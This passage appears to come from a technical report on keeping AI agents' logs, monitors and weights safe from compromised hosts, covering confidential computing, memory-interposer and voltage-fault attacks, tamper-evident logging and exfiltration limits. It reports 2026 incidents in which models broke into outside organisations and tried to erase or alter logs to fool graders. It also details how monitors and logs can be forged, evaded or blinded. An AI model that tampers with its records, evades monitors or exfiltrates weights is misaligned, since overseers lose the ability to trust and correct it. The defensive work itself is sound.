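Gu and colleagues could not verify the path that matters most for weights. Programs load weights onto the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU computing, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed. The researchers could see that CUDA obtained encryption keys but could only infer how it used them. Asad and Grunseid later counted 17,505 decryption operations, covering 8.44 GiB, while a program copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CPU. This suggests that the GPU had encrypted all of the copied data. They did not report the same count for copies from the CPU to the GPU, the direction in which weights travel.

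### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, so they have an interest in reporting low overheads. But their method is careful. They ran each workload on the same server with confidential mode on and off and changed nothing else. NVIDIA also reports low single-digit overheads.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, with tuned software | under 1% |
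| Language model on four GPUs, with tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Language model on eight GPUs, with tuned software | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Language model on one GPU, with standard software | 35% to 39% |

In confidential mode, calculations on the GPU still run at full speed. The delay comes from communication, mainly from launching GPU routines. Each launch took 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.45 with the mode off, because the command must cross an encrypted channel. A language model may launch hundreds of routines for every token. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and launched it as a unit, confidential mode added only 4% to the time.

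The other overhead comes from encrypting NVLink traffic, and software can't remove it. It most affects models that read long inputs and write short outputs, as a monitor does when it reads a transcript and returns a verdict. A monitor small enough to run on one GPU avoids this overhead because it sends nothing over NVLink.

Most of the 35% slowdown under confidential computing comes from the inference software, so an operator who sees it may be wrong to conclude that confidential computing is too slow. The study did not measure startup or attestation, and it assumed that the system was secure.

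### Who is protected from whom

Confidential computing protects the tenant from the provider's administrators, the hypervisor, the host's kernel and other tenants. An attacker who escaped a container and gained full control of the host would still not have direct access to the weights in a protected virtual machine on that host.

Encryption does not protect data from other programs inside the protected virtual machine, because the CPU decrypts it for any program there that the page tables allow to read it. Tool code that runs beside the inference server therefore faces the same barriers as on an unprotected machine: page tables, a shared kernel and a shared GPU driver. If it gains root in the virtual machine, it can read the weights. Gu and colleagues likewise say that a compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the protection of the GPU.

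The protection also limits what overseers can see. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the hardware disables breakpoints, traces and counters inside the protected environment, so nothing outside it can monitor execution. On the B200, NVIDIA's profiler disabled its own GPU tracing. A monitor on the host can still see when the virtual machine sends data and how much, but not what its programs are doing. Only a monitor inside the same environment can directly see tool code misbehave, and the tool code can reach that monitor.

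Neither NVIDIA nor the CPU makers promise availability, so the host can stop a protected virtual machine at any time. This is a drawback for a tenant but useful for oversight, because the operator can shut down an agent it can't inspect. An agent that took over a host might start a protected virtual machine to work unobserved. The key server would not give it the weights, because the virtual machine's software would have the wrong hash, and anyone who regained control of the host could shut the machine down.

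Tool code should therefore run outside the protected virtual machine that holds the weights and the monitor. It can run in an ordinary virtual machine, which the operator can inspect. The harness stays inside the protected machine.

### Published designs and where they log

The paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic describes a setting in which the model's owner, the user who supplies data, and the provider of the computers do not trust one another. A small program in the protected environment decrypts the weights and the user's input, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. All three parties should be able to inspect the program's source code and confirm that the running version matches it, for example by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results.

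The paper recommends that the key server log every release of the key to the weights, so that investigators can trace illicit use. For especially risky models, the operator can keep the key server offline except when it is needed. These measures would expose an unauthorized copy of the model when it tries to start, but they would not record what an authorized copy does after it starts.

By contrast, the paper says users should be able to verify that nobody saves or logs their inputs in a form that others could read later. Because an agent's transcript consists largely of such data, outside overseers cannot read the transcript if a service follows this requirement strictly, unless the user agrees to an exception. A monitor inside the protected environment could still send them only its verdicts.

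The key server's location also affects security. Running it in the provider's cloud is convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. Running it on the developer's own machine avoids that risk but takes more work to build securely. It can also run inside the protected environment. According to the paper, a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this for models that need the two highest levels of protection. The key server must also reject retired versions of the protected program. Otherwise, an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw and obtain the key through it.

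Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a variant of confidential inference for accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only software that has access to decrypted weights. The loader runs only programs that a build server has signed, and the build server signs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

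This design suits the agent problem better than putting a whole server into one protected environment, because tool code that broke into the inference server could send requests to the loader but couldn't get the weights from it. However, the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic relied on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. An attacker who took over the hypervisor might still reach the loader.

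User prompts instead go through an API server, which decrypts each prompt, handles most of the request, and encrypts it again before passing it on. Anthropic does not say where transcripts would go, but this server already has the readable text and would be a natural place for a log or a monitor. The company is also considering having the loader run the model only when a safety classifier has signed the request. Disabling the classifier would then stop the model instead of leaving it unmonitored. The classifier's signing key would have to stay out of reach of any tool code. Anthropic described all of this as early research.

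Commercial services are moving the same way. Cohere's *Security Model*, which documents an encrypted inference service, says the service's design protects prompts and responses even from the infrastructure operator. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will offer something similar by mid-2027. If the provider can't read its customers' requests, any check for misuse has to run inside the protected environment, and the provider has to build it in from the start.

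### Reading encrypted memory from the slot

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, so all data between the CPU and memory passes through the slot connectors. Three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a circuit board plugged in between a module and its slot. The attacker sees only encrypted data there, but the encryption has a weakness.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that TDX, SEV-SNP and similar systems encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. If a block of memory can hold only one of two values, an observer who works out which ciphertext corresponds to which value can read that block from then on. Intel (2025) describes WireTap as building a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values for data with few possible values.

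| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of main memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | records encrypted traffic | makes several addresses lead to one location | records encrypted traffic |
| What the attacker obtains | secrets from SGX, Intel's older system | secrets from protected memory | keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM is more active than the other two. Its interposer gives one memory location two addresses, and the second address leads to memory that the CPU's access controls are meant to protect. An attacker who can write through the second address could restore an old ciphertext, and the CPU would decrypt it without detecting the change, because the encryption keeps no record of when the data was written. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the interposer as low-cost and reports that it evades the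 startup check for duplicate addresses.

*TEE.fail* was the first attack of this kind on DDR5. According to The Hacker News (2025), it uses off-the-shelf equipment that costs under $1,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's system still classed as trustworthy. They also extracted keys from AMD machines with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature meant to stop host software from reading ciphertext. The feature doesn't stop this attack because the interposer reads the ciphertext on its way to the memory module.

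An attacker with a stolen CPU signing key can also defeat the GPU's attestation without breaking into the GPU. The key server relies on the CPU's report to establish that the virtual machine is protected. The attacker can forge that report for an ordinary virtual machine with a genuine GPU attached, and receive the key to the weights. The researchers showed that AI workloads could run this way with no protection. The machine's owner could then read the weights from host memory as soon as the virtual machine decrypted them.

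The GPU's own memory is harder to attack because HBM is in the same package as the GPU chip, with no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package, which would probably destroy the card. Gu and colleagues list such attacks as outside the threat model.

### "Out of scope"

After TEE.fail, Intel said it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

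The vendors announced this limit openly. It is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider's building and staff but worries about hackers or a faulty hypervisor, and much less so for one who distrusts the provider, which has physical access to the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the industry's stated aim of making it uneconomic for a machine's owner to access protected data, but less than $1,000 of equipment is no obstacle to someone who wants the weights of a frontier model. The RAND report's two highest security levels also require protection against physical attacks, which these CPUs do not provide for their main memory.

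A real repair would require changing the CPU's encryption circuit. An older desktop version of SGX resisted these attacks by varying the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes an additional endorsement from the organisation that runs the machine.

An attestation report shows that it was signed with a genuine CPU's key, but an attacker may have extracted that key in a laboratory. Developers should therefore set the key server to accept reports only from listed machines, whose owner has recorded where each one is and who has opened it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the same problem of assuring a customer that a protected virtual machine runs in a data center. A list doesn't protect against an attacker who owns a listed machine.

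Attestation keys can also leak without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan server CPUs. The researchers ran their own code on the CPU's security processor, then used a flaw in its access controls to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. This attack is more relevant to AI agents than an interposer is, because an agent can run software but cannot open a server. A key server that protects valuable weights should reject attestation reports from Milan processors.

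### Faults from voltage and clock speed

A processor works in steps set by a clock. In each step, signals must pass through the circuits before the chip stores the result. Lower voltage slows the signals, and a faster clock leaves them less time. If the voltage is too low or the clock is too fast, the chip stores a wrong value.

ECC and memory encryption don't catch such an error, because it happens in the calculation, before the result reaches memory. The CPU then encrypts the wrong result as usual. A hash of the weights would still match, but a monitor that made calculation errors might fail the kind of test input that *LM-Fix* uses.

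Plundervolt, disclosed in December 2019, caused such errors from software. An attacker with root on the host could use an undocumented Intel setting to lower the CPU's voltage just enough to produce wrong results inside SGX. Researchers recovered cryptographic keys from these results. Intel responded with firmware updates that lock the setting. The attack required no physical access, so an agent that had taken over an unpatched host could in principle have done the same.

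The work on NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which combine a CPU and a GPU for cars and other devices, required physical access. In 2021, researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage of a Tegra X2 while it was starting. This re-enabled a test program that NVIDIA disables in finished products, and they used it to bypass the chip's secure boot.

Secure boot is also the basis of attestation on a data-center GPU. If someone could make an H100 accept altered firmware, its attestation reports might no longer be trustworthy. Gu and colleagues report that on boards with a separate security chip, both that chip and the GPU's built-in startup code check the first piece of firmware, so an attacker would have to defeat both checks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that fault injection generally demands more of an attacker than attacks on memory do.

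| To cause the fault | The attacker must control |
|---|---|
| Plundervolt | root on the host, with the voltage setting unlocked |
| Tegra X2 | the power supply on the circuit board |
| Similar attack on a GPU from software | a voltage or clock setting that goes beyond safe limits |

Whether a host can reach such a setting on a GPU in confidential mode depends partly on the 1,042 register locations that stay readable. The host may not be able to write to them, and even a change to a clock setting would be harmless if the firmware enforced safe limits. The host may also be able to reach the settings through the server's management controller, which works independently of the operating system and which Gu and colleagues include among the attacker's tools. Before relying on confidential mode against a hostile host, a customer should ask NVIDIA which voltage and clock settings remain available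 through either route, and whether the attestation report would show a change to them.

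## Keeping logs and monitors on separate machines

Containers, GPU partitions and encrypted memory are all meant to keep tool code away from oversight state on the same machine. If the logs and the monitor are on a separate machine with its own processor and memory, a bit flip or corrupted page table on the tool code's server can't reach them, even if it gives an attacker control of that whole server.

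The two machines still need a connection so the host can send its log entries, and administrators often manage both with the same accounts. After a takeover, the host may also send false entries.

### A second server, a network card or a controller

The simplest arrangement is a second server that receives each log entry over the network, stores it and runs the monitor. This server can detect directly when entries arrive and when they stop, but it relies on the host to report their contents accurately.

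Keeping logs on a separate machine does not protect them if the host holds a password or key that also works on the log server, because an attacker with root on the host can use it to log in. Another weak point is that the two machines' management controllers may share a network. The host's credential should only let it add log entries. It should not allow reading, because agents on different hosts could exchange messages through a log that their hosts can both write and read.

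NVIDIA's BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own Arm processor cores and memory. In DPU mode, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, all network communication to the host passes through a virtual switch that the Arm cores control. Software on the card can therefore see which connections the host opens through the card and how much data they carry, without relying on the host to report them. It usually can't read encrypted connections, and it can't detect commands that run entirely on the host.

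How well the card withstands a captured host depends on its mode:

| Mode | What the Arm cores do | Does the card trust the host? |
|---|---|---|
| NIC (default on SuperNIC products) | nothing; the card is an ordinary network adapter | yes |
| DPU (default on DPU products) | control the network traffic | yes |
| Zero-trust | control the network traffic | no |

NVIDIA thus ships both kinds of card in a mode that trusts the host, which is the wrong default for a server that runs untrusted code. In zero-trust mode, the host's administrator can't access the card from the host, and the data center's staff manage it through the Arm cores or the management controller. Operators can set each restriction separately, so they should check each one. NVIDIA's manual for the tool that sets them, *mlxprivhost*, says most take effect immediately, but opening or closing RShim, a direct management link between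 host and card, requires a power cycle. An operator who skips the power cycle may leave that link open.

The card also monitors only traffic that passes through it. If the server has a second network adapter, or its management controller has a separate port, data can leave that way unobserved. Its Arm cores would probably be too slow to run a monitor with 8 billion weights, so the card is better suited to counting, filtering and forwarding than to judging transcripts.

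Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes the separation further in its Nitro System. According to AWS, Nitro cards control the system and handle input and output independently of the main board's processors and memory. Only a small hypervisor remains on the main board. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the system's components never start outbound communication in normal operation. A single hardened service listens for commands, carries them out and returns the results, and both sides check the parameters they exchange. Lin and colleagues want NVIDIA's driver to treat messages from the GPU as untrusted too.

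Nitro's separation is meant to keep AWS's own staff and customers' virtual machines away from the controls. AWS (2026) says the security company NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and affirmed its security claims. The review is useful evidence about administrator access, but it doesn't show that two virtual machines on one main board are safe from each other's memory faults, since they may use the same memory chips. A customer who wants the monitor on separate memory has to rent a separate physical machine. AWS runs the Nitro cards itself, so customers can't install a monitor on them, but a developer that builds its own servers could copy the design.

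| | Second server | BlueField in zero-trust mode | Nitro cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe itself | when entries arrive or stop | connections through the card and their volume | input and output of virtual machines |
| What it must believe from the host | the content of every entry | anything that happens inside the server | anything that happens inside a virtual machine |
| Links that remain | network, shared accounts, management network | the card's slot, RShim unless closed, management controller | system bus to the hypervisor, network commands |
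| Who can install a monitor | the operator | the operator | AWS |

A second server and a DPU work well together. The server reads the transcript, and the DPU supplies a count of outgoing data that the host can't falsify.

### Three entries in a tamper-evident log

A log entry exists only on the host until it reaches the second machine, but cryptography can make later changes to it detectable. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log for a machine that an attacker may eventually capture and that contacts a trusted machine only occasionally.

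Their method has two parts. Each entry includes a hash that depends on all the entries before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The host also uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry. After writing an entry, the host runs the key through a one-way hash to get the next key, and erases the old one. Leaving out the encryption that the published scheme also applies, the rules for entry j are:

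Y_j = hash(Y_(j−1), D_j)

Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)

A_(j+1) = hash(A_j)

D is the entry's text, Y is the link in the chain, A is the key, and Z is the authentication code. The trusted machine knows the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every code.

Suppose the example server writes three entries:

| Entry | Text | Key that makes its code | Key on the host afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
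| 1 | agent runs the test suite | A1 | A2 |
| 2 | agent starts a GPU job | A2 | A3 |
| 3 | monitor raises an alarm | A3 | A4 |

The GPU job in entry 2 is an attack, and it succeeds while the host is writing entry 3. The attacker now has the first two entries and A3. The host has already erased A1 and A2, and nobody can calculate them from A3 because the hash is one-way.

| What the attacker tries | What the trusted machine finds |
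|---|---|
| Writes "monitor reports nothing unusual" as entry 3 | a valid entry, because the attacker has A3 |
| Adds false entries 4, 5 and so on | valid entries, because A3 leads to every later key |
| Changes entry 2 to "agent edits a file" | a wrong code, because a new one requires A2 |
| Removes entry 2 and moves entry 3 into its place | a wrong code in second place |
| Removes entry 2 and ends the log after entry 1 | a valid but unfinished log |

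The attacker can hide the alarm but can't hide the GPU job that made the attack possible, except by cutting off the end of the log. If the takeover had come a moment later, after the host had replaced A3 with A4, the alarm would have been safe too. Keeping the delay short helps. Logging software often queues entries before processing them, and a queued entry has no code yet.

Schneier and Kelsey detect a shortened log by requiring a closing entry, which can't be written without the right key, so a log without one is suspicious. But a server crash also leaves a log without a closing entry, and tool code that can crash a GPU may be able to cause a crash that would explain the missing entry. The trusted machine should therefore expect an entry at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened, and keep the number and link of the last entry it received. If it has already received Y2, the link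 for entry 2, a log that ends after entry 1 can't be complete.

The scheme works only if every copy of the old keys is erased. A snapshot of the virtual machine taken before entry 1 would contain A1, and so would a copy of memory that the operating system wrote to disk at that time. Anyone who found either one could rewrite the whole log. An attacker who can read host memory but not yet change it can also copy the current key and use it later to forge the entries from that point on.

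Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, studied how to replace keys so that a stolen key doesn't endanger earlier ones, with audit logs as one application. With shared secret keys, though, anyone who can check an authentication code can also produce one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the two tasks with public-key cryptography. An outside auditor could then verify an AI developer's logs without being able to forge them, which matters if the developer and the auditor don't fully trust each other.

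The full scheme has two more features that suit a cluster of AI servers. It encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's authentication key, so an attacker who captures the host can't read earlier entries. Without this, the attacker might learn which actions the monitor had flagged and which it had missed. Servers can also exchange their current links and write them into each other's logs. To change past entries on one server, an attacker would then also have to tamper with the copies on the others.

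### Copies the host cannot erase

Cryptography can't stop someone who controls a disk from deleting its contents. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires hardware that can't erase data, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. An operator today would more likely use storage that blocks anyone from deleting or overwriting a file until a set date. This protects the log even if an attacker later takes over the log server, as long as the server's administrator account can't lift the restriction.

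According to the same paper, a permanent connection to the trusted machine is better where one is available, and chained keys are the substitute. How often the computer should send entries depends on how quickly an attacker might take over. If someone might capture it in any given minute, the paper suggests sending entries at least once or twice a minute.

GPUThor took only about a minute on an A6000 with ECC off, so a server with such a card shouldn't rely on sending logs at intervals, however short. The harness can instead send each log entry before it runs the command, and wait for the log server to confirm that the entry is stored. The record of the command that starts an attack then leaves the host before the attack begins.

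Sending logs to a separate machine takes little bandwidth. If an agent runs one command a second and each entry is 10 KB, the log grows by 864 MB a day. A thousand such agents produce 10 MB per second, about 8% of a one-gigabit connection. Their logs total 864 GB a day, so operators will want to compress old entries or move them to cheaper storage.

OpenAI's investigation of its 2026 incident offers some evidence that this separation matters. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to convince automated graders that they hadn't cheated. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This was not a strong test of the logs, because the models apparently aimed at the graders and made little effort to mislead human reviewers. But it shows that an agent may try to edit its own record even when no outside attacker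 tells it to.

### Slowing down a copy of the weights

Logs are easier to move to another machine than weights, which have to be in GPU memory while the model runs. A developer can still keep all other copies of the weights encrypted on separate storage that only a few accounts and programs can reach. Research clusters tend to accumulate copies because training saves the weights repeatedly and different teams load them for different experiments, and the weights could be stolen from any of these copies.

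After its incident, OpenAI moved the saved weights of the model family involved to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began encrypting the weights under new keys. An intruder who may have copied an old key can't use it to decrypt the newly encrypted weights, but changing keys doesn't protect weights that someone has already decrypted and taken.

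The developer can limit how fast data leaves the machine that holds the copy in use. Text is much smaller than the weights, so a limit that allows normal text output can still make the weights slow to copy. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model (roughly 500 billion weights at two bytes each) would take about 11.6 days to transfer.

| Speed of outgoing data | 16 GB monitor | 1 TB model |
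|---|---|---|
| 125 MB per second (one gigabit) | 2 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 4.4 hours | 11.6 days |
| 100 KB per second | 1.9 days | 116 days |
| 10 KB per second | 18.5 days | 3.2 years |

A limit of 1 MB per second would hardly affect a server that returns only text, since 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each come to 40 KB. The limit protects a very large model well but a small one much less, because someone could copy the small one overnight.

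An attacker who accepts a less accurate copy can round each 16-bit weight to four bits, which cuts the transfer time from 11.6 days to 2.9. If a hundred servers hold the same model and each may send 1 MB per second, together they can send the whole model in under three hours. The developer therefore needs a limit on total traffic where the cluster connects to the outside, as well as a limit for each machine.

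An attacker with root on the host could remove an upload limit enforced there, so the limit should be enforced by a BlueField card in zero-trust mode or by a network switch. A strict limit is easier to set if the tool code runs on a different machine. Agents sometimes have good reasons to upload large files, and a sandbox machine that holds no weights can have a faster connection than the server that runs the model.

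A transfer limit only delays data theft, so someone has to notice the transfer before it finishes. Traffic that stays just below the limit for days looks different from normal traffic, which rises and falls with demand. OpenAI says it now checks its approved network connections for unusual volumes and data theft.

### Security levels and the developers' measures

The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to say how much protection weights need. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to resist. A summary also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 ways to attack weights and says the report estimates which groups could carry out each one. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI,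 describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 against a state that treats the target as a priority.

Rowhammer is one technique among many, and an attacker at the higher levels of this scale would choose whichever of the 38 routes was easiest. Separate logging hardware helps against several of these routes, because the same log records memory faults, the use of a stolen password and the actions of a dishonest employee.

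The speaker in *Security* estimated that most leading developers were between finishing level 2 and firmly reaching level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, and noted that no company states its level publicly. The talk is undated, so the estimate may be old. multipliercg's newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that AI companies can adopt.

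The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July and August 2026 involved networks, software or configuration, not memory faults, according to their *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Operators should fix those problems first. Separate hardware remains just as useful, because a log on another machine survives a takeover of the host through either software or hardware.

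OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe these measures:

| Area | What OpenAI says it has done or is doing |
|---|---|
| Untrusted code | requires virtual machines for high-risk code |
| Network | controls connections at the sandbox and again at the cluster |
| Shared services | isolates, restricts or replaces those that untrusted code can reach |
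| Detection | adds sensors on hosts and traps that reveal intruders |
| Monitoring | requires it for all training and tests with tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above |

The network controls are independent of the sandbox, so code that breaks out of its virtual machine should still meet a second barrier. OpenAI's plan assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. That assumption is also right for a log server, because many hosts can reach it and it has to read whatever they send. OpenAI doesn't say whether its logs and monitors run on physically separate machines.

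The monitoring in the table is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes while it works. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but didn't run them on the evaluations where it happened. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a new kind of attack.

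Even an alert that reaches responders may not stop the activity that triggered it. On June 27, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is also working on tools that end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

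Thirty minutes is a reasonable response time when an agent is exploring a network, but much too long for a memory attack that takes a minute. For severe alerts on a server with a vulnerable GPU, the harness should stop the tool code, then let people decide whether to restart it.

Protecting a log doesn't help with activity that was never recorded, and Anthropic's disclosures show gaps in its monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own report, says that Anthropic's offline monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters. In one case where a permission was bypassed, Anthropic could not confirm part of its account because no monitoring record existed.

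Victims don't reliably detect activity that the logs miss. Anthropic reported in July that its models had gained access to three outside organisations, and that the two it had reached hadn't detected the activity themselves. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says the company has since planned changes to containment and monitoring, introduced rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

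### Cost, delay and false reports

An operator has to buy or rent a second server for the logs, and another GPU to move the monitor off a shared one. The cost per agent falls quickly with scale because one log server can serve a thousand agents, and a monitor on its own GPU can read transcripts from many hosts. An operator with a small budget can start with the log server, which needs no GPU, and leave the monitor on the shared GPU. This would protect old verdicts, but the monitor that produces new ones would still be vulnerable.

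The staff time may cost more than the machines. OpenAI says its security and alignment work after the incident took substantial engineering effort and caused significant cost and delay to its research. That statement covers far more than logging, including a pause in training, so a developer can't use it to estimate the cost of separate logs alone.

The delay depends on what the harness waits for. A log server in the same building can usually confirm an entry within a few milliseconds, which barely slows an agent. A monitor's verdict takes longer. If an agent runs a command every two seconds and each verdict also takes two seconds, waiting for every verdict would halve the agent's speed. If only one command in twenty has to wait, such as those that start a GPU job or open a new network connection, the average time per command rises from 2 seconds to 2.1. The monitor can review the other nineteen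 afterwards. The operator has to choose carefully which commands must wait, because an attack that uses only the others would run before the monitor had reviewed it.

The most serious objection to a separate monitor is that it receives only what the host sends. After a takeover, the host can keep sending it an invented transcript that shows nothing unusual. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it covers the software the host started with and wouldn't detect a bit that changed an hour later. A network card that counts outgoing data can expose some false transcripts. If the transcript shows an agent editing text while the card records 50 GB leaving the server, one of the two records must be wrong.

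A better answer is to run the tool code in a sandbox on its own machine and have the harness write the log on another. An attacker who takes over the sandbox's machine can then falsify the results of commands but not the list of commands the model issued, because the harness records each command before sending it. In the three-entry example, entry 3 would also be genuine, because A3 would never have been on the captured machine.

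The monitor is still exposed to the text in the log. Tool output may contain instructions meant for the model that reads it, or malformed data meant to exploit the software that processes it. OpenAI's plan for stronger sandboxes covers software that an attacker could compromise while it processes model outputs, and a monitor is a clear example. The monitor should run in its own sandbox, with permission to read the log and add verdicts but not to change earlier entries, so that the log stays intact even if the monitor is compromised.
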